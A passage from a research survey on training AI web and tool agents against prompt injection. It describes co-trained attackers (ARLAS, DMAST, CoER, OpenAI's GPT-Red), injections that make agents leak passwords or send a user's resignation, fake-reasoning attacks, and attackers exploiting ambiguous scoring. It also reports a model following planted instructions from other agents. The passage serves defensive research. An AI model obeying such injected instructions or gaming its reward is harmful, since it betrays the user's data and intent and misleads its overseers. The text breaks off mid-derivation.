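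An opponent pool changes what the defender learns. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the pool contains rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, a defender that always plays scissors averages (−1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0. Always playing rock or paper also averages 0, so the defender gains nothing by switching moves. When the attacker returns to rock, the pool's average and the best reply shift only a little. If both players keep choosing the best reply to the other's whole history, the share of each move settles at one third, a mixture that no opponent can exploit.

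The comparison with rock-paper-scissors is imperfect, because a player can make only one move at a time, whereas a web agent could learn to resist two kinds of injection at once. More often, the agent's problem is that it forgets earlier defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, describe an agent that learns to resist an attacker's current pattern and loses its defence against an older one. If the attacker returns to the older pattern, the agent has to learn that defence again. An opponent pool keeps the older pattern in the training data.

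Some systems don't use a pool. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains chatbots to resist harmful requests, freezes the attacker while the defender learns, then trains the attacker in turn.

### Two studies of co-trained web agents

Wang and colleagues built ARLAS to train web agents with a pool of attackers. The agent works on websites in BrowserGym, a test environment that presents pages as text. The agent's prompt contains invented private data, such as a password and an address. At each step, the attacker reads the page and adds an injection meant to make the agent reveal that data. A program then checks whether the agent typed any of it.

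Small models rarely succeed in either role at first, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reward. The team therefore collected 10,000 rollouts from larger models and trained the attacker and the agent to imitate the successful rollouts. During the co-training that follows, the agent faces an attacker drawn at random from all versions saved so far. The attacker faces only the newest agent, so it can't earn rewards with tricks that work only on older ones.

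ARLAS picks each saved attacker with equal probability, so the newest one appears in about a tenth of the agent's rollouts by the tenth iteration and in fewer after that. This helps keep the agent from forgetting how to resist earlier attacks, but gives it less practice against the latest ones. AdvSim2Real limits this effect by fixing the share of new attacks, and Hashmi and colleagues save old injections instead of old attackers.

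Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B with ARLAS. They report that the trained agents leaked data less often and completed more tasks than the original models, and that the attacks became more varied during training.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to agents that see screenshots as well as the accessibility tree. In their system, *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST), the attacker inserts page code, which changes both views at once and can add working buttons and forms. An agent might type a password into a fake error box because it believes it is real, even if the page contains no planted instructions. This makes DMAST's attacks closer to scam pages than those of the other systems discussed here. However, the underlying website and the user's task are still legitimate, and DMAST counts only leaks of private data as harm.

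Before training, Liu and colleagues measured how much the visual part of an attack mattered. They ran Gemma 3 27B on simple tasks from the MiniWob++ benchmark, with 1,000 rollouts in each condition. The agent leaked data in 24.1% of rollouts when the attack appeared only in the accessibility tree, 34.4% when it appeared only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when it appeared in both.

DMAST trains in three stages. First, a smaller model imitates a larger one's successful rollouts as both attacker and agent. Next, a helper model that sees both the clean and attacked pages writes reasoning that continues the user's task and never mentions the attack. The agent learns to reproduce this reasoning. In the final stage, one model plays both attacker and agent, with different instructions for each role. DMAST has no opponent pool, so the agent always faces the current attacker.

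On tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark not used in training, the leak rate fell from 41.2% for the untrained agent to 21.4% after training. Completion under attack rose from 6.2% to 10.2%. A rollout ends when the agent leaks data or completes the task, so no rollout counts as both, and these figures imply that the share that did neither rose from about 53% to 68%. Most of the leaks that training prevented therefore became failures without a leak rather than completed tasks.

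The payoffs in ARLAS and DMAST may contribute to this kind of weakness. Both give the agent +1 for completing the task safely and −1 for any other outcome. An agent that fails the task but protects the data gets the same −1 as one that leaks a password, so the agent gains nothing by stopping when it can't finish safely.

### Searching for attacks and training a separate guard

The attacks can keep up with the agent even if the attacker never learns. In CODEL, Yang and colleagues replace the trained attacker with a tree search. For each task, the branches represent when to inject, what kind of attack to use and the exact text, which the model GLM-5.2 writes. The search favours branches where attacks have often succeeded and where the agent took a long time to visibly depart from its task, but it occasionally tries neglected branches too. After each round, the agent trains on what the search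 found, and the search continues against the updated agent.

The tree keeps its records from earlier rounds, so CODEL retains past attacks without needing a pool of saved attackers. The search can't collapse through its own training, but it depends on what GLM-5.2 can write. Yang and colleagues report that the attack success rate on benchmarks for tool agents fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. The agent completed 83.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 60.2% with the best competing defence.

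*WARD* co-trains an attacker with a separate guard model that looks for injections on behalf of a web agent. The guard first learns from about 177,000 examples collected from 719 web addresses and platforms, then trains against the attacker, which keeps a memory of previous attempts. Some of the training attacks target the guard itself. This matters because the guard also reads the hostile page, and an attacker that fools it may reach an agent that has not been trained to resist attacks.

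### CoER: several injections within one task

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of fixed attacks, co-training and opponent pools. The tool agents work in seven simulated settings, including shopping, banking and email. The attacker and the agent both start as Qwen3.5-9B.

A task in CoER can contain several places where the attacker may inject text, each usable once. Before writing a new injection, the attacker sees the agent's visible actions since the last one, but not its private reasoning, and learns that the earlier attempt failed. In one shopping task, the agent responded to an injection by widening its search, and the next injection presented the harmful action as a condition for seeing fuller results.

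This feedback makes the attacker stronger. With up to three injections per task, a trained attacker succeeded against the untrained agent in 38.75% of cases with full feedback and 29.57% with none. Allowing more injections also helps the attacker. Against a co-trained agent, the success rate was 14.24% with one injection and 27.46% with no limit, so a test with a single injection would have missed almost half of the successes.

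CoER's payoffs separate stopping safely from being compromised. The agent receives +1 if it completes the task safely, −0.2 if it stays safe but doesn't finish, and −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not it also completes the task. If s is the share of rollouts that are safe and complete, and a is the share in which the attack succeeds, the average payoff is

1.2s − 0.8a − 0.2

An agent that stops every time has an average reward of −0.2. Continuing has a higher average reward whenever s is more than two thirds of a. Even the untrained agent's results under adaptive attack average about −0.06, which is above −0.2, so the reward doesn't favor refusing everything. On a fake store, where the agent should stop, a developer would have to change the −0.2 reward.

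The training has three stages:

1. Two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attack the untrained agent. The attacker learns to imitate 3,995 successful sequences, including the failed attempts within them.
2. Attacker and agent train together on 12,705 task set-ups, about a quarter of them without attacks. In the attacked tasks, 40% of pairings match the two latest models, 25% match the latest agent with an earlier attacker, and 25% match the latest attacker with an earlier agent. The other 10% use fixed templates.
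3. The saved attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A program keeps only the rollouts in which the stronger model stayed safe and completed the task. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 of these demonstrations, including 853 in which no attack appeared.

The pool for each role holds up to four saved models, which the system selects partly by their past rewards. The co-training stage used 56 GPUs, most of them to run rollouts.

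### What each part of CoER contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested each agent three times on 157 clean tasks, 168 fixed attacks and 1,187 adaptive attacks. Every agent faced the same adaptive attacker, which came from the co-training stage. It could respond to an agent's actions within a task but didn't learn between tasks.

| Agent | Clean completion | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Safe completion under adaptive attack |
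|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.92% | 13.10% | 41.31% | 39.60% |
| Trained on fixed templates | 75.58% | 4.96% | 31.03% | 46.70% |
| Co-trained without a pool | 80.04% | 4.56% | 28.14% | 52.93% |
| Co-trained with a pool for each role | 79.19% | 4.37% | 25.78% | 54.84% |
| Co-trained with pools, then fine-tuned on demonstrations | 80.47% | 0.40% | 0.22% | 76.24% |

The three agents in the middle rows perform almost the same under fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, training on fixed templates lowered the attacker's success rate by 10.3 percentage points, co-training by another 2.9 and the pools by another 2.4. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then lowered it by 25.6 points. Each row describes a single trained agent, so the smaller differences could change if training were repeated.

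The co-trained agent did much better than the untrained agent when both faced the same attacker. During co-training, however, its average reward fell from 0.302 in the first quarter of the recorded rollouts to 0.186 in the last, while attacks succeeded more often. A developer watching only these numbers might have concluded that the agent was getting worse.

Another comparison tested the pools separately, before the agents had seen any demonstrations. Of the 1,187 adaptive attacks, 338 succeeded with no pool, 332 with only a pool of attackers (similar to the arrangement in ARLAS), 327 with only a pool of agents, and 313 with both. The attacker pool alone therefore made almost no difference. Forgetting may have been a minor problem in this run, partly because even without a pool, the agent kept practising against fixed templates.

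The pools had a larger effect on the attacker. Without them, the final attacker succeeded against the untrained agent in 57.40% of the rollouts where it had a chance to inject, compared with 65.65% when both roles had pools. The attacker seems to have learned a wider range of attacks by practicing against older agents, which behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four agents to separate the effect of co-training from that of the demonstrations. Two started from the untrained model and two from the co-trained one. In each pair, one agent learned from demonstrations that the stronger models gave under fixed attacks, and the other from demonstrations they gave while facing the saved attackers. The table shows the success rate of adaptive attacks on each agent.

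| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.00% | 5.98% |
| Co-trained | 9.01% | 0.25% |

All four agents learned from demonstrations, and even the one with no contribution from co-training reached 15.00%, well below the 25.78% that co-training with pools achieved without demonstrations. Imitating stronger models was therefore more effective than co-training alone, at least against this attacker.

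Co-training still helped in two ways. Starting from the co-trained agent lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points with either set of demonstrations. Using the saved attackers to collect the demonstrations lowered it by about 9 points from either starting model. But these attackers came from the same co-training run as the test attacker, so some of the 9 points may reflect the agent's familiarity with the test attacker's style. Zhang and colleagues also didn't collect demonstrations with an attacker like RETA's, which is trained once against a frozen agent. Their results show that strong attackers produce better demonstrations than fixed templates, but not that the attackers had to be co-trained.

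### Further attacks on the finished agent

The 0.25% success rate is for one attempt per case, but a real attacker can try again. Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every case and counted the case as lost if any of the eight attempts succeeded. The finished agent lost 59 cases (4.97%), compared with 3 in the single-attempt test. The seven later attempts added an average of eight new losses each, so the single-attempt figure came from an unusually weak attempt. The agent fine-tuned without co-training lost 23.00% of cases under the same eight-attempt test.

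The team also froze the finished agent and let a co-trained attacker keep learning against it. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of 0.59% (seven successes), then fell below its starting point. This is encouraging, but an attacker that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. A search that started from a different kind of attack might have done better.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and agent share a base model, and that a different model might find weaknesses theirs missed. One of CoER's outside tests did use a different attacker, GPT-5.4, on 949 pairs of user tasks and attack goals, and let it rewrite a failed attack once. GPT-5.4 succeeded against the untrained agent in 37.41% of cases, the co-trained agent in 15.81% and the finished agent in 14.12%. GPT-Red instead varies the defenders, training its attacker against several of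 them.

The demonstrations had almost eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but they prevented only 16 more of GPT-5.4's 949 attacks, though they did raise safe completion from 70.39% to 77.13%. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, they reduced the success rate of the stronger version of its fixed injections from 17.35% to 1.97%. The demonstrations therefore helped much more against other authors' fixed injections than against an unfamiliar attacker that could adapt. Most of the protection against GPT-5.4 came from the co-training stage. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the agent trained on fixed templates against GPT-5.4, so that training, which takes fewer resources, might have achieved some of the same reduction.

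## What have AI laboratories done with production models?

The agents trained with CoER, RETA and AdvSim2Real are small research models. OpenAI has used similar methods, with far more computing power, on the models in its commercial products. Anthropic and Google have reported on their own browser agents. Nearly all of this work concerns prompt injection rather than scam pages.

### The attacker behind ChatGPT Atlas

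OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in web agent, in October 2025. In December it updated the agent because its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI had trained this attacker, a language model, with reinforcement learning to make the browser agent carry out harmful tasks, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

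Before committing to an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker then revises and retests the draft, often several times. OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's reasoning, which neither CoER's attacker nor a criminal has, will help it find attacks before outsiders do.

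The attacker steered the agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that human testers had not. In the published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that the current version fails to resist. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards around the model. By late December, all Atlas users had an agent trained this way. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

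OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams and social engineering that target people, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes a more sceptical researcher, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who argues that automated searches can catch obvious failures but don't change the underlying problem that agents lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Training can make an agent's mistakes rarer, and limiting its permissions would reduce the harm from those that remain.

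Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* in June 2026 that the security firm LayerX had tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their guardrails. One demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it does show that Atlas was still vulnerable after six months of further work.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained on a much wider range of tasks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model.

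GPT-Red and a group of defenders learned together. Many of their tasks involved tool calls, in which an agent asks an outside program to do something, such as search the web or open a page. Each training iteration had seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, any files or conversation that belong to it, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool call. It also gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
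3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues from there.
6. The system scores both models. GPT-Red has to achieve its harmful goal, while the defender has to resist the attack and complete the user's task.
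7. Both models learn from their rewards.

GPT-Red can rehearse its attack, which AdvSim2Real's attacker couldn't do. However, it has to inject the attack in the place it is given, whereas AdvSim2Real's attacker could choose when to inject. Wallace and colleagues measured the value of rehearsal using an attacker with no special training. Given the same number of trials, the attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each trial than when it made independent attempts.

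GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a limited set of files. On the page selling headphones, it could rewrite a customer review, but it couldn't change the developer's instructions or how the agent's browser works. This is a reasonable model of prompt injection, where an outsider controls a small part of someone else's site, but a poor model of a fake store, whose owner controls every page the agent visits there.

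Programs and language models carry out the validity check. They may, for example, reject an attack that is too long or that doesn't match the format the tool normally returns. Without these checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing things that a real outsider couldn't reach. When GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must also preserve the facts that the user's task depends on, a check that AdvSim2Real lacked.

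OpenAI's attackers found gaps in the scoring. In one chat task, the developer's rules banned emojis and other symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting ambiguous cases like this as a common trick.

Two of the training environments resemble a web agent's work. In one, GPT-Red edits the text of a single website before the defender reads it. In the other, the defender navigates by screenshots, and GPT-Red uses an image generator to fill a fixed region of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a user's comment. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks involving images. That could be an important gap, given how effective screenshot attacks were in DMAST's tests.

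### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the attacker faced a single defender and often showed mode collapse. If one trick reliably beats the only opponent, the attacker gains nothing by learning another. OpenAI therefore added more defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different types of attack. No single trick works against all of them, so GPT-Red gets more reward by using its trial runs to find the current defender's weaknesses.

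Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. But they don't report the same test for an attacker trained against only one defender, so the size of the benefit is unclear. CoER's opponent pools likewise helped the attacker more than the agent.

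GPT-Red's training also showed little sign of the rock-paper-scissors problem, at least on the attacker's side. On one task, the team tested attackers saved at different points in the run against defenders saved at different points. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, including early ones. An attacker trained against defenders that didn't learn did well mainly against those defenders and was more likely to end up using only a few strategies.

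A separate experiment compared three sources of attacks for training a small GPT-5 model: an ordinary model with suitable instructions, the same kind of model with trial runs, and an attacker that kept learning alongside the defender. Training against the attacker that kept learning gave the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a controlled test of co-training, but it covered only what the company calls direct prompt injection, where a user types the attack into the chat to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI uses "indirect" for instructions planted in web pages, emails and other third-party content, which is what the rest of this report means by prompt injection.

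A large number of successful attacks is not good evidence that the attacks are varied. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a university study in which two automated tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

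The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 cases and the other copy in 11 of 40. The researchers suspect that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks, because both tools measure variety by differences in wording. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

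### What GPT-5.6 gained

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that trained alongside it. The agent in RETA also learned from an attacker that had trained against other models, although GPT-Red's opponents were learning too.

Wallace and colleagues ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset for each broad type of task, such as web search, and one entire domain (coding tasks in which the agent uses many tools). GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

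This split is harder than a random one because the agent must resist attacks stronger than any it trained on. However, the same attacker wrote both halves, so they may share patterns. The excluded datasets and coding domain test whether the resistance carries over to new tasks, but not whether it carries over to a new attacker.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in scenarios from a public competition that neither it nor GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-Red could rehearse against each model, and the models had no outside safeguards. The attack success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This differs from the range of 50% to 89% because those tests included attacks that OpenAI had selected for their strength, while the competition figure averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts.

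The largest improvement was against fake reasoning, in which the attacker writes text that looks like the model's own thoughts so that the model acts on it as its own conclusion. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These were direct attacks in a chat, so the figures don't measure how well a web agent resists a hostile page. An early version of GPT-Red had also discovered this type of attack, which gave OpenAI time to train against it.

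The comparison cannot isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues note, however, that GPT-5.1 received substantial robustness training, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. They began training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, or with GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's general capabilities were unaffected and that its gain in robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for either claim.

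### When the examiner is also the trainer

OpenAI designed and ran all of these tests, and GPT-Red wrote the attacks in most of them. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks could learn to recognise their style without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. CoER's finished agent, for example, almost never failed against its own attacker but was much less resistant to GPT-5.4.

GPT-Red is at least good at finding attacks that work. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this advantage comes from practice. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers with a single attack, and considerably better when it could try its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an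 expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

One of OpenAI's tests did use attacks written by people, taken from the same public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after OpenAI corrected one scoring error. This is better evidence of general resistance, because the attacks didn't come from GPT-Red. But OpenAI replayed existing attacks, so nobody could revise them in response to GPT-5.6. The test may also have been fairly easy, since human testers had succeeded in only 13% of the scenarios against the much weaker GPT-5.1.

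OpenAI later gave a more precise figure for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks. The rates for the other two versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at a rate of about 3.8%, many attacks still succeed when attackers make hundreds or thousands of attempts.

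### What an outside test adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, allows a comparison between GPT-Red's results and an outside tester's. Astra, released in September 2026, received further training of the same kind. In the GPT-Red tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra, about an 18-fold reduction.

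The security firm Gray Swan tested the same two models with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold reduction.

The two tests count success differently, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's estimates would imply attack success rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a roughly 3.5-fold reduction. So Astra improved against attacks that GPT-Red didn't write, but much less than against GPT-Red's. The tests also covered different tasks, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much of the improvement is specific to the training attacker.

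Another test in the same system card shows a more obvious gap in Sol's training. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task with no internet connection but access to a simulated message board. Earlier posts on the board told the agent to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time, although it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and resisted more than 96% of them. Astra read or posted on the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

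OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical failure rate. OpenAI presents the test as one of unwanted communication between agents rather than of prompt injection, but the posts were third-party text with instructions to depart from the user's request. Sol may have failed because it had learned to distrust commands in search results and web pages but not requests that seemed to come from other agents.

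In OpenAI's fixed tests for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model help with harmful requests), half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI's prompt injection results would be easier to interpret if those tests used the same design.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also trains its models against attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the common method of rewarding a model for resisting malicious inputs. These inputs come from human testers, models instructed to produce them, or real attacks on the product. Unlike with GPT-Red, the attacker doesn't learn, so the supply of new attacks is more limited.

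Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that combines injection techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. The published results separate the model's own resistance from that of the safeguards around it, which makes them more informative than a single score for the whole product. In the table, the figures for the 4.5 models come from Anthropic and show the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's system card, show how often at least one of 200 attempts succeeded against an agent that operates a graphical interface.

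| Model | Setting | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Browser, per attack | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Browser, per attack | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

In the browser tests, the safeguards made a larger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 without them. An adversarially trained model is therefore only part of a product's protection, and a result for the whole product may show little about the effect of the training.

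Attack success also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but single attempts against the graphical agent succeeded 17.8% of the time. A developer that reported only the coding result would mislead readers about how the model behaves on web pages.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues, describes how Google ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and fine-tuned the model to resist them. Wallace and colleagues group this work with earlier efforts that used attackers without special training, or that trained attackers on narrow goals in a few environments.

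Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a safer place to run such tests, a synthetic web with thousands of simulated sites that Google has also built for testing Chrome's automatic browsing feature. When the agent opens what looks like an ordinary web address, a local program intercepts the request and returns a simulated page. Google wanted to keep the real addresses because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently. Unlike WebWorld, this system serves sites that Google generated beforehand, and every test can start from the same state.

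### What the newest system cards report on browsing

Anthropic's figures for browser agents have changed quickly. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had a hijacking rate of 31% before safeguards took effect. The company's browser test had 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic found that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injections, including in browser use.

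These figures don't form a reliable trend. Opus 4.8's rate without safeguards is almost four times the 8.0% for the older Opus 4.5, more likely because the test was harder or the counting was different than because the model is weaker. The drop from 31% to zero could exaggerate the progress if the zero includes the safeguards and the 31% doesn't. The zero also applies only to the attacks in the test. In Gray Swan's broader test, attacks on Opus 5 still had a success rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That is lower than Astra's 8.5%, but the two tests may have used different attacks and safeguards, so the results don't establish which model is more robust.

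Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant than Opus 5. However, the system card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

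There is less public evidence on Google's models. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents around the release of Opus 4.8 and found no published injection results for the Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. That would suggest Carbon is unusually resistant, but PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in presenting its benchmark as uniquely difficult.

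Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5 shows why results for repeated attempts are more useful than a single rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that attacks almost never work in some scenarios but work repeatedly in others, so an attacker who can find the vulnerable scenarios may succeed much more often than the single-attempt rate implies.

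OpenAI's system card for Astra reports how often agents made unauthorised transactions in simulated workplace applications, including web browsers, but doesn't give a separate prompt injection rate for browsing. The tests were difficult because the instructions were ambiguous and the permissions were complicated. Without further guidance, the older model, Sol, made an unauthorised transaction in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, which OpenAI's products include by default, Sol's rate fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%. The policy reduced Sol's rate by almost as much as switching to Astra without the policy. Similarly, a one-sentence warning sharply reduced payments to scam sites in ScamWorld.

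## What changes when the page lies instead of giving orders?

CoER, GPT-Red and similar systems train an agent to keep to its user's request, which is enough against an injected instruction. Scoring is also easy because the injection doesn't change the request, so a program or a judge can compare the agent's actions with the request.

On a fake store, that comparison gives the wrong answer. An agent that pays for the headphones has done what the user asked, but the store will never send them. The request doesn't show this, and the page may not either.

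AdvSim2Real rewards its attacker for a success flip, in which an injection turns a completed task into a failed one. This reward could spoil the training if the attacker could replace an honest shop with a fake one and the judge still checked only whether the agent had completed the request. If the agent paid the fake shop, the judge would record a success and the attacker would get no reward. If the agent recognised the fraud and left, the judge would record a failure and the attacker would get its full reward. Because the agent is rewarded for completing tasks, it would learn to ignore signs of fraud.

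### What a scam generator needs

Something other than the attacker has to decide which sites are fraudulent. If the attacker could label its own pages, it could build an ordinary shop, call it fake and collect a reward whenever the agent bought something. A judge that sees only the page would also be unreliable, because a convincing scam would fool it too. The environment needs a record that the attacker can't edit, showing who owns each domain, whether the seller ships and how much the card will be charged. A world model such as WebWorld doesn't keep this record, so a developer would have to add one.

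*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment with nine simulated marketplaces, each with a catalogue that holds every product's true price and features. A program checks that exactly one product best satisfies the user's request, and an agent succeeds only if it buys that product, however the marketplace presents the choice. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents similarly on phishing, in which an impostor page collects passwords or personal details. Each of its 15 fictional services has one official web address. A log records what the agent submits and where it goes, so the agent's own account of events doesn't affect the score.

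The generator also needs to produce an honest counterpart for each scam page. If every generated shop in training were fake, an agent could get a perfect score by never buying anything. In its two main tests, CredLeakBench pairs every phishing case with a legitimate one that has the same service and style of request but the genuine address. CAVEAT runs each task twice with the same catalogue, once plainly and once with eight steering techniques, such as sponsored placement and fees that appear late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of the plain runs and 17.3% of the steered ones. Without the plain runs, nobody could tell whether the steering or the difficulty of the shopping caused the low score.

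Good legitimate counterparts to scam sites are hard to build. ScamWorld's legitimate and scam sites came from the same construction process, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that certain fake trust signals appear only on the scam sites. An agent trained there could learn to treat those signals as proof of fraud.

Finally, the reward has to make both kinds of mistake costly. Suppose the agent earns +1 for buying from an honest shop or for leaving a fake one, −1 for abandoning an honest shop and −10 for paying a fake one. If q is the probability that the shop is fake, the average rewards are

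buying: (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q

leaving: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Buying is better when q is below 2/13, or about 15%. A larger penalty for paying a fake store would lower that threshold, and a larger penalty for abandoning an honest one would raise it.

Even this reward treats leaving a fake store as a complete success, although the user still has no headphones. CredLeakBench separately tests whether an agent can avoid a phishing trap and then log in at the genuine site. The phishing message concerns a real bill or account problem, and the agent can find the genuine address in its saved account records or in an earlier email. The best of seven models, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed nothing in this test, but it never reached the genuine site. A developer who wants the agent to buy the headphones elsewhere would have to reward that separately.

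### What the agent can learn from a perfect copy

Even with all of this in place, there is a limit to what an agent can learn from the page alone. The argument comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other: a generator produces fake examples, usually images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that each example is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) works out the best that any discriminator can do.

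The same calculation applies to shops. Let p_honest be how often a given page appears among honest shops and p_scam how often it appears among the generator's fakes. If training uses equal numbers of each, the best discriminator chooses its output D for that page to maximise

$$p_{\text{honest}} \log D + p_{\text{scam}} \log (1 - D)$$

The first term rewards a high D when the page is honest, and the second rewards a low D when it is a scam. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

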